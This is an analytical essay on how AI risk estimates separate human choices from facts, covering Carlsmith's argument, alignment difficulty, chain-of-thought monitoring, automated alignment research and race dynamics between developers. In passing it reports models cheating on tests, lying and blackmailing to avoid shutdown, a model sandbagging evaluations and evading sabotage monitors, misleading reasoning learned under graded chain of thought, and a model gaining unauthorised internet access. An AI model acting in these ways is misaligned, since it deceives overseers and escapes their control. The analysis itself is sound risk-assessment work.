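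### Choices and facts in Carlsmith's argument

Published arguments about AI risk usually mix choices and facts within the same step. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good test case because it divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and make plans with an accurate understanding of what power would let them do. The table sorts his premises by what people could decide.

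| Premise | Choice or fact | What people could decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Mostly fact | How much to invest in the research, and whether to stop it |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Both | Taxes, liability rules and bans that change the incentives |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | Mostly fact | What evidence of safety buyers and regulators demand |
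| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with an impact on the scale of $1 trillion in damage | Both | Which systems to deploy, and what to give them access to |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Both | Recalls, new laws, international agreements and bans |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | Mostly a value judgement | How to define the outcome |

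The third premise is mainly about alignment difficulty, and it comes closest to a pure state of nature. Even there, how attractive a system looks depends partly on what its buyers know and what the law requires of them. The sixth premise, unlike the others, depends mainly on what makes a future bad, so it would come under measures in RAND's scheme. It also depends partly on what AI systems would do with their power, which is a fact to be discovered.

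The most important human choices are in the fifth premise. Carlsmith thought it plausible that AI systems would first steal money or seize infrastructure and that people would contain them. Companies might then recall products and governments might pass laws, and a frightening enough failure might lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise be out of the question. He pointed to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back partly because of accidents, and to human cloning, which people have avoided largely for ethical reasons. He also wrote that correction could fail if capabilities advanced too quickly for anyone to learn from early failures, or if safer methods cost so much that careful developers fell behind careless ones.

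In an influence diagram, these corrections would be decisions with arrows running into them from earlier accidents. Nobody can choose in 2026 to respond to an accident that hasn't happened, and some dangerous systems may behave well until they are too powerful to stop. But a government can set up the means of responding, such as a legal power to order recalls, and forecasters can make an estimate conditional on those means being in place.

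Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the probability of the whole chain. The result was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Both figures include his guesses about what companies and governments would do, so the rise does not by itself show whether he had become more worried about the technology or about the people in charge of it. The argument is still useful to a policymaker because the probabilities are multiplied. If a power to order recalls halved the probability of the fifth premise and left the others unchanged, it would also halve the total.

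### The difficulty of the problem and the competence of the response

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separates facts of nature from human choices. His problem profile is the set of technical facts that determine how hard the alignment problem is, such as which kinds of training lead AI systems to scheme against their developers, and how much performance a developer loses by keeping a system's reasoning readable to humans. He describes this profile as uncertain and "set by Nature". His competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which civilisation would avoid losing control, and he calls it much more "up to us".

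By the law of total probability, the overall chance of failure is the average of the risks under each problem profile, weighted by how likely each profile is. The invented example has two profiles, easy and hard, and a more competent civilisation has a lower risk in each. Caution lowers the overall risk by 18.4 percentage points, 16 of which come from the hard profile. The value of a choice can therefore depend heavily on a fact that the people choosing cannot change.

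Carlsmith divides competence into three abilities, which he calls safety progress (developing more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (telling how dangerous a development would be), and capability restraint (holding back when necessary). He compares them to what someone needs to explore a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a torch for seeing it, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

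Restraint alone covers caution by individual developers, limits on their computing power, voluntary agreements, government enforcement, and public pressure such as protests and boycotts. These would be spread across nearly every column in the table of readers. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that any given "we" has limited control. For a single government or company, most of civilisation's competence is a matter of chance. He also includes a background factor, which covers things like the quality of institutions and the population's health and education, and which improves or weakens all the other factors. People create these conditions, but no reader of an estimate could change them much within a few years. His distinction identifies what humanity as a whole could do differently, but an assessor still has to work out which parts of that the reader controls.

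A tool for calculating p(doom) can leave out human choices. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* introduces a probability tree that a team built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme for AI safety research projects. Users choose a danger and a period, then enter probabilities for four questions: whether AI makes the danger more likely, whether the threat comes mostly from one AI system or from several, whether a single dominant system has an internal model of the danger it causes, and whether it expects that danger to occur. A working draft included a node for helpful human policy, but the published tree has none. One reader asked how likely governments were to start taking the risk seriously, and another said that the chance of a strong treaty banning development affected their own estimate more than the questions about what an AI system knows or expects.

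A policy node would have been useful even as a chance node, because the tool calculates how much the overall probability changes with each number the user enters. In the invented example, raising the probability of caution from 0 to 1 lowers the overall estimate by 18.4 points, which is the difference between the two conditional estimates. Because conduct in the example is independent of alignment difficulty, a user who entered a probability for caution would also learn how much caution reduces the risk.

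Without such a node, users have to build their expectations about policy into the other numbers. Herrington also describes a feature that compares two people's trees and finds the disagreements that account for the gap between their totals. If Ruth and Omar used it without the node, Ruth would have to enter higher probabilities of catastrophe than Omar on branches about AI systems, and the tool would show a disagreement about AI. With a node for developers' conduct, it would attribute the whole gap between 21.5% and 14.1% to their different expectations of governments and companies.

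## Is alignment difficulty really a fact of nature?

In the table of readers, alignment difficulty was the only factor that nobody controlled. The argument for this classification starts with a training method that a developer has written down in full, including the data, the computing power and the way it rewards the system's answers. How often that method produces a system that does what its developers intend is a fact about the method. A government can ban the method or certify it as safe, but no vote or board decision changes how the resulting systems behave.

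Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario for how difficult alignment is. In optimistic scenarios, safety failures have very little chance of causing a catastrophe, because techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. Those techniques were reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, which trains a system to follow a written set of principles. In intermediate scenarios, alignment takes substantial further work, and in pessimistic ones it is impossible. Anthropic attached no probabilities to the three and hoped research would show which one holds.

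Two of the company's researchers have since drawn different conclusions from the evidence. Jan Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying. Anthropic then ran automated audits in which one AI system tried to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judged the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models of four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Nobody has solved the problem for systems whose actions people can't follow. He hopes people will only need to build an AI researcher that is as good at alignment as they are and can be trusted to take over the work.

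In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger agrees that most current language models are fairly well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, he would put the problem at the easy end of the scale, around the level of inventing the steam engine, and would not expect them to fail. But he thinks the problem involves more than that. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which depicts a blogger's intuitions, takes the middle position that more capable models are also better aligned, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

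These writers mostly agree about how current models behave. They disagree about a factual question, which is how far that good behaviour will extend to systems that people can no longer check.

### How the developer's method changes the difficulty

Leike's reassuring evidence also counts against treating difficulty as purely a fact of nature, because the models became safer through a team's work. Most of the worrying models of early 2025 would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic wrote training material aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike adds that it would be just as easy to make an equally capable but malicious Claude. The chance of a safe system therefore depends on the method a developer chooses and how much time and labour it devotes to the work.

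Developers can choose whether to grade a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they act. They monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that omits it. But during reinforcement learning, a model learns to do whatever automated graders score well. If the graders also score its reasoning, the model may learn to write misleading reasoning, a danger OpenAI described in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The company's training guidelines of September 2026 therefore say that automated graders should not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

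Developers have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning during some of its recent training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether the mistake had made its models harder to monitor. Redwood also noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake, in 8% of training episodes for some models.

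Monitoring has become harder despite the rule. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less often includes anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a little less reassuring if the monitors relied on the written reasoning, because a model that reveals less there will also trigger fewer flags.

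Part of the decline may come from a design choice. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more of the work before writing anything down. The experts who objected feared that other developers would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Another part may come with capability, if more capable models are better at controlling what they write. A developer could then avoid that part only by not building a more capable model, which is a much greater sacrifice than hiding some text from a grader.

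### What automated researchers did to the cost of labour

AI systems can also do some alignment work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude looked for ways to use weak AI models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce known kinds of misbehaviour.

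They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

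share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. An AI monitor read the agents' code and blocked any method that copied a stronger model or used test material.

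The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' best methods closed 85%. This comparison favours the agents, which could revise their work and keep the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans submitted ideas without seeing scores. Anthropic says Claude's best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Still, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that had one, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the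 chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the test covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

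For failures that developers can measure, this is good evidence that difficulty depends partly on the price of labour. It is much weaker evidence about the problems that Leike considers unsolved, because the agents need a benchmark, and nobody has one for failures that are new, very rare or beyond people's ability to judge. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only during days of autonomous work. Testing fixes for those would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. They also didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but they weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

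### The relation between effort and risk

The two cases conflict only if "difficulty" means the probability that developers fail. That probability depends on what developers do, so it cannot be a state of nature. But developers cannot choose how much risk would remain at each level of effort, from a hurried launch to a decade of careful research, so the state of nature is this whole relation between effort and risk.

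Savage's scheme has room for such a state, since one can equally read a state as assigning an outcome to every act. Write e for developers' effort, meaning their methods, time and labour together, and rᵢ(e) for the risk at that effort if state i is the true one. The conditional estimate is then

R(e) = P(state 1) × r₁(e) + P(state 2) × r₂(e) + …

People choose e. Each function rᵢ describes one way the world might be, and the probabilities express uncertainty about which function is correct. In the invented table, "easy" and "hard" are two such functions.

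Anthropic's three scenarios can be drawn as curves of risk against effort. In the optimistic scenarios, risk is low even with little effort. In the intermediate ones, it starts high and falls as effort increases. In the pessimistic ones, it stays high however hard developers work on alignment, and falls only if they decide not to build the system. Extra effort therefore reduces risk most in the intermediate scenarios. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk depends strongly on how much people try, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. That is a claim about the slope of the curve, which can't be given as a single probability.

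Hiding the reasoning from graders and choosing an architecture both count as effort. Cheap automated research doesn't change the curve, but it lets a developer with a fixed budget move further along it. Carlsmith's problem profile, the part of the problem he calls "set by Nature", also makes the most sense as a description of the curve.

The curve of risk against effort depends on when the choices being considered begin, because an architecture that a developer adopted last year is a fact for anyone deciding today. An estimate should therefore include that date. Nobody can draw the whole curve, since effort has no common scale, but an assessor can estimate the risk at two or three points on it.

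### Learning the difficulty and changing it

Money spent on alignment can go towards finding out how hard it is or making it easier. To compare the two using the invented table, suppose that catastrophe is a loss of 100 units and caution a loss of 10. Racing then has an expected loss of 27 units, and caution has an expected loss of 10 + 8.6 = 18.6, so caution is the better choice for someone who knows nothing more. The next table shows the results if the decision-maker first learns for certain whether alignment is easy or hard.

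| Alignment turns out to be | Cost of caution | Cost of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (60%) | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 | Racing |
| Hard (40%) | 10 + 20 = 30 | 60 | Caution |

With perfect information, the expected cost falls from 18.6 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15. Decision analysts call this saving of 3.6 units the value of information. If the decision-maker could instead make alignment easy, the cost would fall to 5, and the saving of 13.6 units is the value of control. Partial control can also be worth more than perfect information. Research that raised the chance of "easy" from 60% to 80% would lower the expected cost of caution to 14.8, slightly below the 15 achieved with perfect information.

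In this example, perfect information also raises the risk of catastrophe, from 8.6% under caution to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%, because the decision-maker responds to good news by racing. Whoever bears the burden of caution benefits, but people who bear none of it and would suffer in a catastrophe are worse off.

The result depends on the size of the losses. When alignment is easy, caution still lowers the risk by four percentage points, which is worth more than 10 units if the loss from catastrophe is more than 250. Caution is then the better choice whatever the decision-maker learns, so the information has no value. Making alignment easy is still valuable. For instance, if the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 units, making alignment easy lowers the expected loss from 96 to 20. Outside such a simple example, information could still help researchers choose which methods to work on.

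Real tests can also be wrong. Researchers can study difficulty with "model organisms", which Transformer describes as toy settings where researchers see how readily real models become misaligned and which remedies work. Suppose a test always gives the right result for an easy problem but sometimes wrongly classifies a hard one as easy. With the original costs, every ten percentage points of such errors adds 1.2 units to the expected cost, so a test that misses 30% of hard problems has no value. This kind of error is a practical concern because Astra can underperform without being detected.

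### Leaving the difficulty uncertain without a precise probability

The least trustworthy numbers in the example are the 60% and 40% probabilities that alignment is easy or hard. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes handling this kind of uncertainty by stating how strong the evidence is on each side.

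Lohn's example is a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, or about 17%. Up to four faces could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6, or about 67%. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it shrinks as more faces become visible.

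A single probability doesn't show this gap. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might hold the view [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence either way.

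Combining several experts' judgments is harder. Lohn imagines two experts, one who assigns 15% to catastrophe and one who assigns 20%, and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule for combining their judgments gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2% each, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming, and accepts that analysts have more practice judging probabilities.

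The method suits alignment difficulty better than catastrophe as a whole. Lohn points out that experts do not know when an AI model would deceive people or how society would respond, and a Plausibility for catastrophe combines both kinds of ignorance. Applying the method to difficulty alone leaves society's response as a separate condition. If the evidence supports "hard" to a degree of 20% and "easy" to a degree of 40%, with 40% ignorance, then "hard" has a Belief of 20% and a Plausibility of 60%. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always bound the probability, particularly when experts conflict, but they can for a single consistent body of evidence.

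| | "Hard" at 20% | "Hard" at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with caution | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| Risk with racing | 16% | 38% |
| Total cost of caution | 14.8 | 22.4 |
| Total cost of racing | 16 | 38 |

If catastrophe is a loss of 100 units and caution a loss of 10, caution has the lower expected loss across the whole range. This holds whenever the chance that alignment is hard exceeds one in six, which is the kind of threshold Lempert and colleagues look for. If the evidence supported "hard" only to a degree of 10%, the range would extend below one in six and would no longer settle the choice. The decision-maker would then have to look for better evidence, commit to a single probability, or choose the act whose worst case is less bad, which here is caution.

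## Where do race dynamics belong?

Several companies in at least two countries decide how much effort to put into reducing the risk, and each watches the others. This makes racing hard to classify as a human choice or a fact of nature. People could stop it, so it isn't a fact of nature, but nobody chooses it either. Each developer chooses its own pace, and a race results when several go fast because they expect the others to.

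More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies described this problem in their July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Yet *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. An estimate of the risk "if developers race" therefore assumes a condition that no single company controls. An assessor advising one developer has to decide how to treat all the others. The assessor can assign probabilities to rivals' conduct, as if it were the weather, work it out from their incentives, or treat the pace of the whole industry as one choice that its members might make together.

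### A race between two developers

In the invented example so far, developers act as a single body that is either cautious or racing. Suppose instead that there are two companies, Alder and Birch, and that the risk of catastrophe depends on what both do.

| | Birch is cautious | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is cautious | 8.6% | 22% |
| Alder races | 22% | 27% |

The risk is still 8.6% if both companies are cautious and 27% if both race. If only one races, the risk is 22%, much closer to the higher figure, because one reckless company can cause a catastrophe that affects everybody. Starting from a race, the first company to become cautious lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and the second lowers it by another 13.4. Most of the benefit of caution therefore appears only when both companies are cautious, and the value that Alder's managers put on their own caution depends on what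 they assume about Birch.

### Giving a rival odds

The statistician Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey applied a subjective view of probability to games in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). A player forms a probability for each move the others might make, then chooses by expected value. Game theorists usually look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The philosopher Isaac Levi's *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) restates the argument that no standard of rationality determines what odds a player should give the others' moves. Whether a rival is rational, or believes the player is rational, is an empirical question.

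If Alder is certain that Birch will race, its own caution lowers the risk from 27% to 22% and is worth 5 points. If it gives Birch a 20% chance of being cautious, whatever Alder itself does, the risks are:

- Alder is cautious: 0.2 × 8.6% + 0.8 × 22% = 19.3%
- Alder races: 0.2 × 22% + 0.8 × 27% = 26%

Alder's caution then lowers the risk by 6.7 points. Fixed odds like these may suit an insurer, but a developer that uses them treats the danger from its rivals as given. It may then come to judge its own systems only by the risk they add, known as marginal risk.

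The economist John Harsanyi objected, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that Kadane and Larkey ignored the information that players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about players who are not fully rational. But Alder can use that information when it sets its odds. A worse problem arises if Alder changes its own conduct but keeps the same odds, because Birch may see the change and respond to it.

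The US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem in its 2006 assessment of the risk of biological attacks. The assessment used an event tree, which breaks an attack into steps, including the choice of a target and of a biological agent, and gives each step a probability. Engineers use such trees for accidents in nuclear power stations, where equipment fails without anyone choosing it. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its chapter on *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* argues that event trees alone are not enough to model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions to achieve their aims.

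Fixed odds can make a defense look more effective than it is. Suppose the tree gives terrorists a 60% chance of using anthrax and a 40% chance of using plague, and either attack would kill 1,000 people. A vaccine that made anthrax harmless would appear to cut the expected deaths from 1,000 to 400. But terrorists who knew about the vaccine would use plague, and the expected deaths would still be 1,000.

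Rival AI developers are not trying to cause a catastrophe, so their reactions won't necessarily cancel out a precaution. If one company slows down, a competitor might slow down too, and an estimate that assigns fixed odds to the competitor's behavior would then understate the value of caution. The competitor might also speed up to take the lead.

### Working out what a rival will do

A developer can try to predict these reactions from what its rivals want. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) takes this approach with a simple mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes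 a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much safety the teams choose in a Nash equilibrium. The calculation is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating an equally safe rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. The team also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives:

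s = µ/(en), with a probability of disaster of 1 − µ/(en).

This holds while µ is below en. Above that point, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
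|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, but e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| The same, but µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Each of the lower rows changes one number in the top row. Reducing enmity or giving skill more weight always makes the outcome safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many competitors.

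Surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know all capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to full safety, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so it takes almost no precautions when its lead is very small.

This model calculates the developers' conduct, so nobody has to supply odds for it. Governments or the teams could still change some of the inputs, for example by merging projects or building trust between teams. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ, because technology largely determines it. That makes µ close to a state of nature, like alignment difficulty.

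The percentages are not estimates of the real danger. Any team in the model can make its AI completely safe by choosing s = 1, which rules out Anthropic's pessimistic scenarios. The model also assumes that all teams have the same enmity and settle into equilibrium.

Adversarial risk analysis relaxes the assumption that players understand one another well. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combined game theory with statistical risk analysis for use in counterterrorism and corporate competition, extending tools such as influence diagrams. In their slides on *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (2009), they criticised game theory for assuming that players share full knowledge of the game, and asked what an analyst should do when a game has several equilibria.

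The method supports one decision-maker, who needs probabilities for the opponent's moves, as in Kadane and Larkey's approach. To find them, the analyst sets out what they believe about the opponent's aims, abilities and way of reasoning, and the probabilities the opponent assigns, then solves the decision problem from the opponent's side (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, *Adversarial risk analysis*, 2020). Because the analyst is unsure of those beliefs, the answer is a probability for each possible move. The opponent need not be a perfect reasoner, and *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2016) even allows for one who acts at random.

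Alder could use the method as follows. Suppose Birch decides after seeing what Alder does, and a catastrophe would cost Birch 100 units. Alder doesn't know what caution would cost Birch. If Alder races, Birch's caution lowers the risk by 5 points, so Birch will be cautious only if this costs it less than 5 units. If Alder is cautious, Birch's caution lowers the risk by 13.4 points, and Birch will pay up to 13.4 units for it. Alder thinks there is a 20% chance that the cost is below 5 and a 50% chance that it is below 13.4. By being cautious, Alder therefore raises the chance that Birch is cautious from 20% to 50%:

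- Alder is cautious: 0.5 × 8.6% + 0.5 × 22% = 15.3%
- Alder races: 0.2 × 22% + 0.8 × 27% = 26%

Alder's caution now lowers the risk by 10.7 percentage points. That is 4 points more than with fixed odds, and the whole difference comes from its effect on Birch. If Birch instead saw Alder's caution as a chance to get ahead and was certain to race, the risk would be 22% when Alder was cautious and 26% when it raced, so Alder's caution would lower the risk by only 4 points.

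Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that his company has a helpful influence of this kind, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. His evidence is his own account of hiring, and it concerns practices that a company can copy without losing much time, so it is little help in judging whether rivals would copy a slower pace.

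### Caution as a joint choice

If Alder and Birch could settle their conduct together, caution would be worth the full 18.4 points, as it is for a regulator with power over both. The three ways of treating Birch give very different values for the same decision by Alder:

| What Alder assumes about Birch | Value of caution |
|---|---|
| Birch will certainly race | 5 points |
| Birch has a 20% chance of being cautious, whatever Alder does | 6.7 points |
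| Alder's caution raises that chance from 20% to 50% | 10.7 points |
| Both companies decide together | 18.4 points |

To make a choice jointly, developers need to agree on its terms. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that when one model fails, its developer pauses and the others pause related work.

Whether companies would keep to such a rule depends on how much they lose by being cautious. Suppose each company would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and the loss from caution is the same for each, whatever the other does.

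| Cost of caution | What each company prefers |
|---|---|
| Below 5 units | Caution, whatever the other does |
| 5 to 13.4 units | Caution if the other is cautious, racing if the other races |
| 13.4 to 18.4 units | Racing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both were cautious |
| Above 18.4 units | Racing, even if the alternative is for both to be cautious |

A cost of 13.4 to 18.4 units creates a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used for the AI companies' position. Either company would then gain by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs enforcement. If the cost is between 5 and 13.4 units, neither company wants to break the agreement while it believes the other is keeping it, so reliable proof of compliance could be enough. The cost of 10 units used in the previous section falls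 in this range.

Real companies probably lose more by being cautious when their rivals race, because they give up customers and their place at the front. That pushes them towards the prisoner's dilemma. They also count only their own losses, but everyone else has a stake in avoiding a catastrophe, so a government could reasonably require caution even when both companies would rather race.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

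The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 by their own count, treated the pace of automated AI research as a joint choice that nobody could yet make. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing such research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a pause. Fortune reported that the tools would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

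*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) set out a plan for slowing AI progress. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who have employee-like access and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on common standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could provide the proof that a joint slowdown requires.

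Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. By December, OpenAI had announced that it would allow evaluators in at least some form, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. This is a fairly clear case of one developer's commitment leading to another's. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of progress.

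There is less sign that developers influence one another's pace. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) for research to make future models more capable. OpenAI paused much of its training in September, but only after one of its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's delay is too recent to show whether other developers will follow it.

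Rivals may not believe the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It also recalls a pledge from June to slow down only if every rival did so, which it calls "a pledge that never has to be kept". In the two-company example, such an offer makes sense for a company that prefers caution when its rival is cautious, but it has no effect until somebody can verify that everyone has slowed.

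Companies may also need a government's permission to make such a deal. Competitors who agree to slow down could be acting as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. In November Amodei therefore asked Congress for binding rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor, and powers to block training or releases. He argues that self-regulation fails if even one company ignores it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. On the same day, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety do not fall behind others.

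Not everyone believes these are appeals to escape a race. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his criticism and notes that eleven weeks after the September essay, there were still no new laws.

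Two days after that essay appeared, Trump rejected an AI slowdown, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He regards AI mainly as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. In early December *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Trump still preferred voluntary safeguards. The same article cites a September poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, so the politics may change.

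In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before a meeting in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned their interests would not always coincide. Sharing information could make a later agreement easier to verify, but it does not commit either country to developing AI more slowly.

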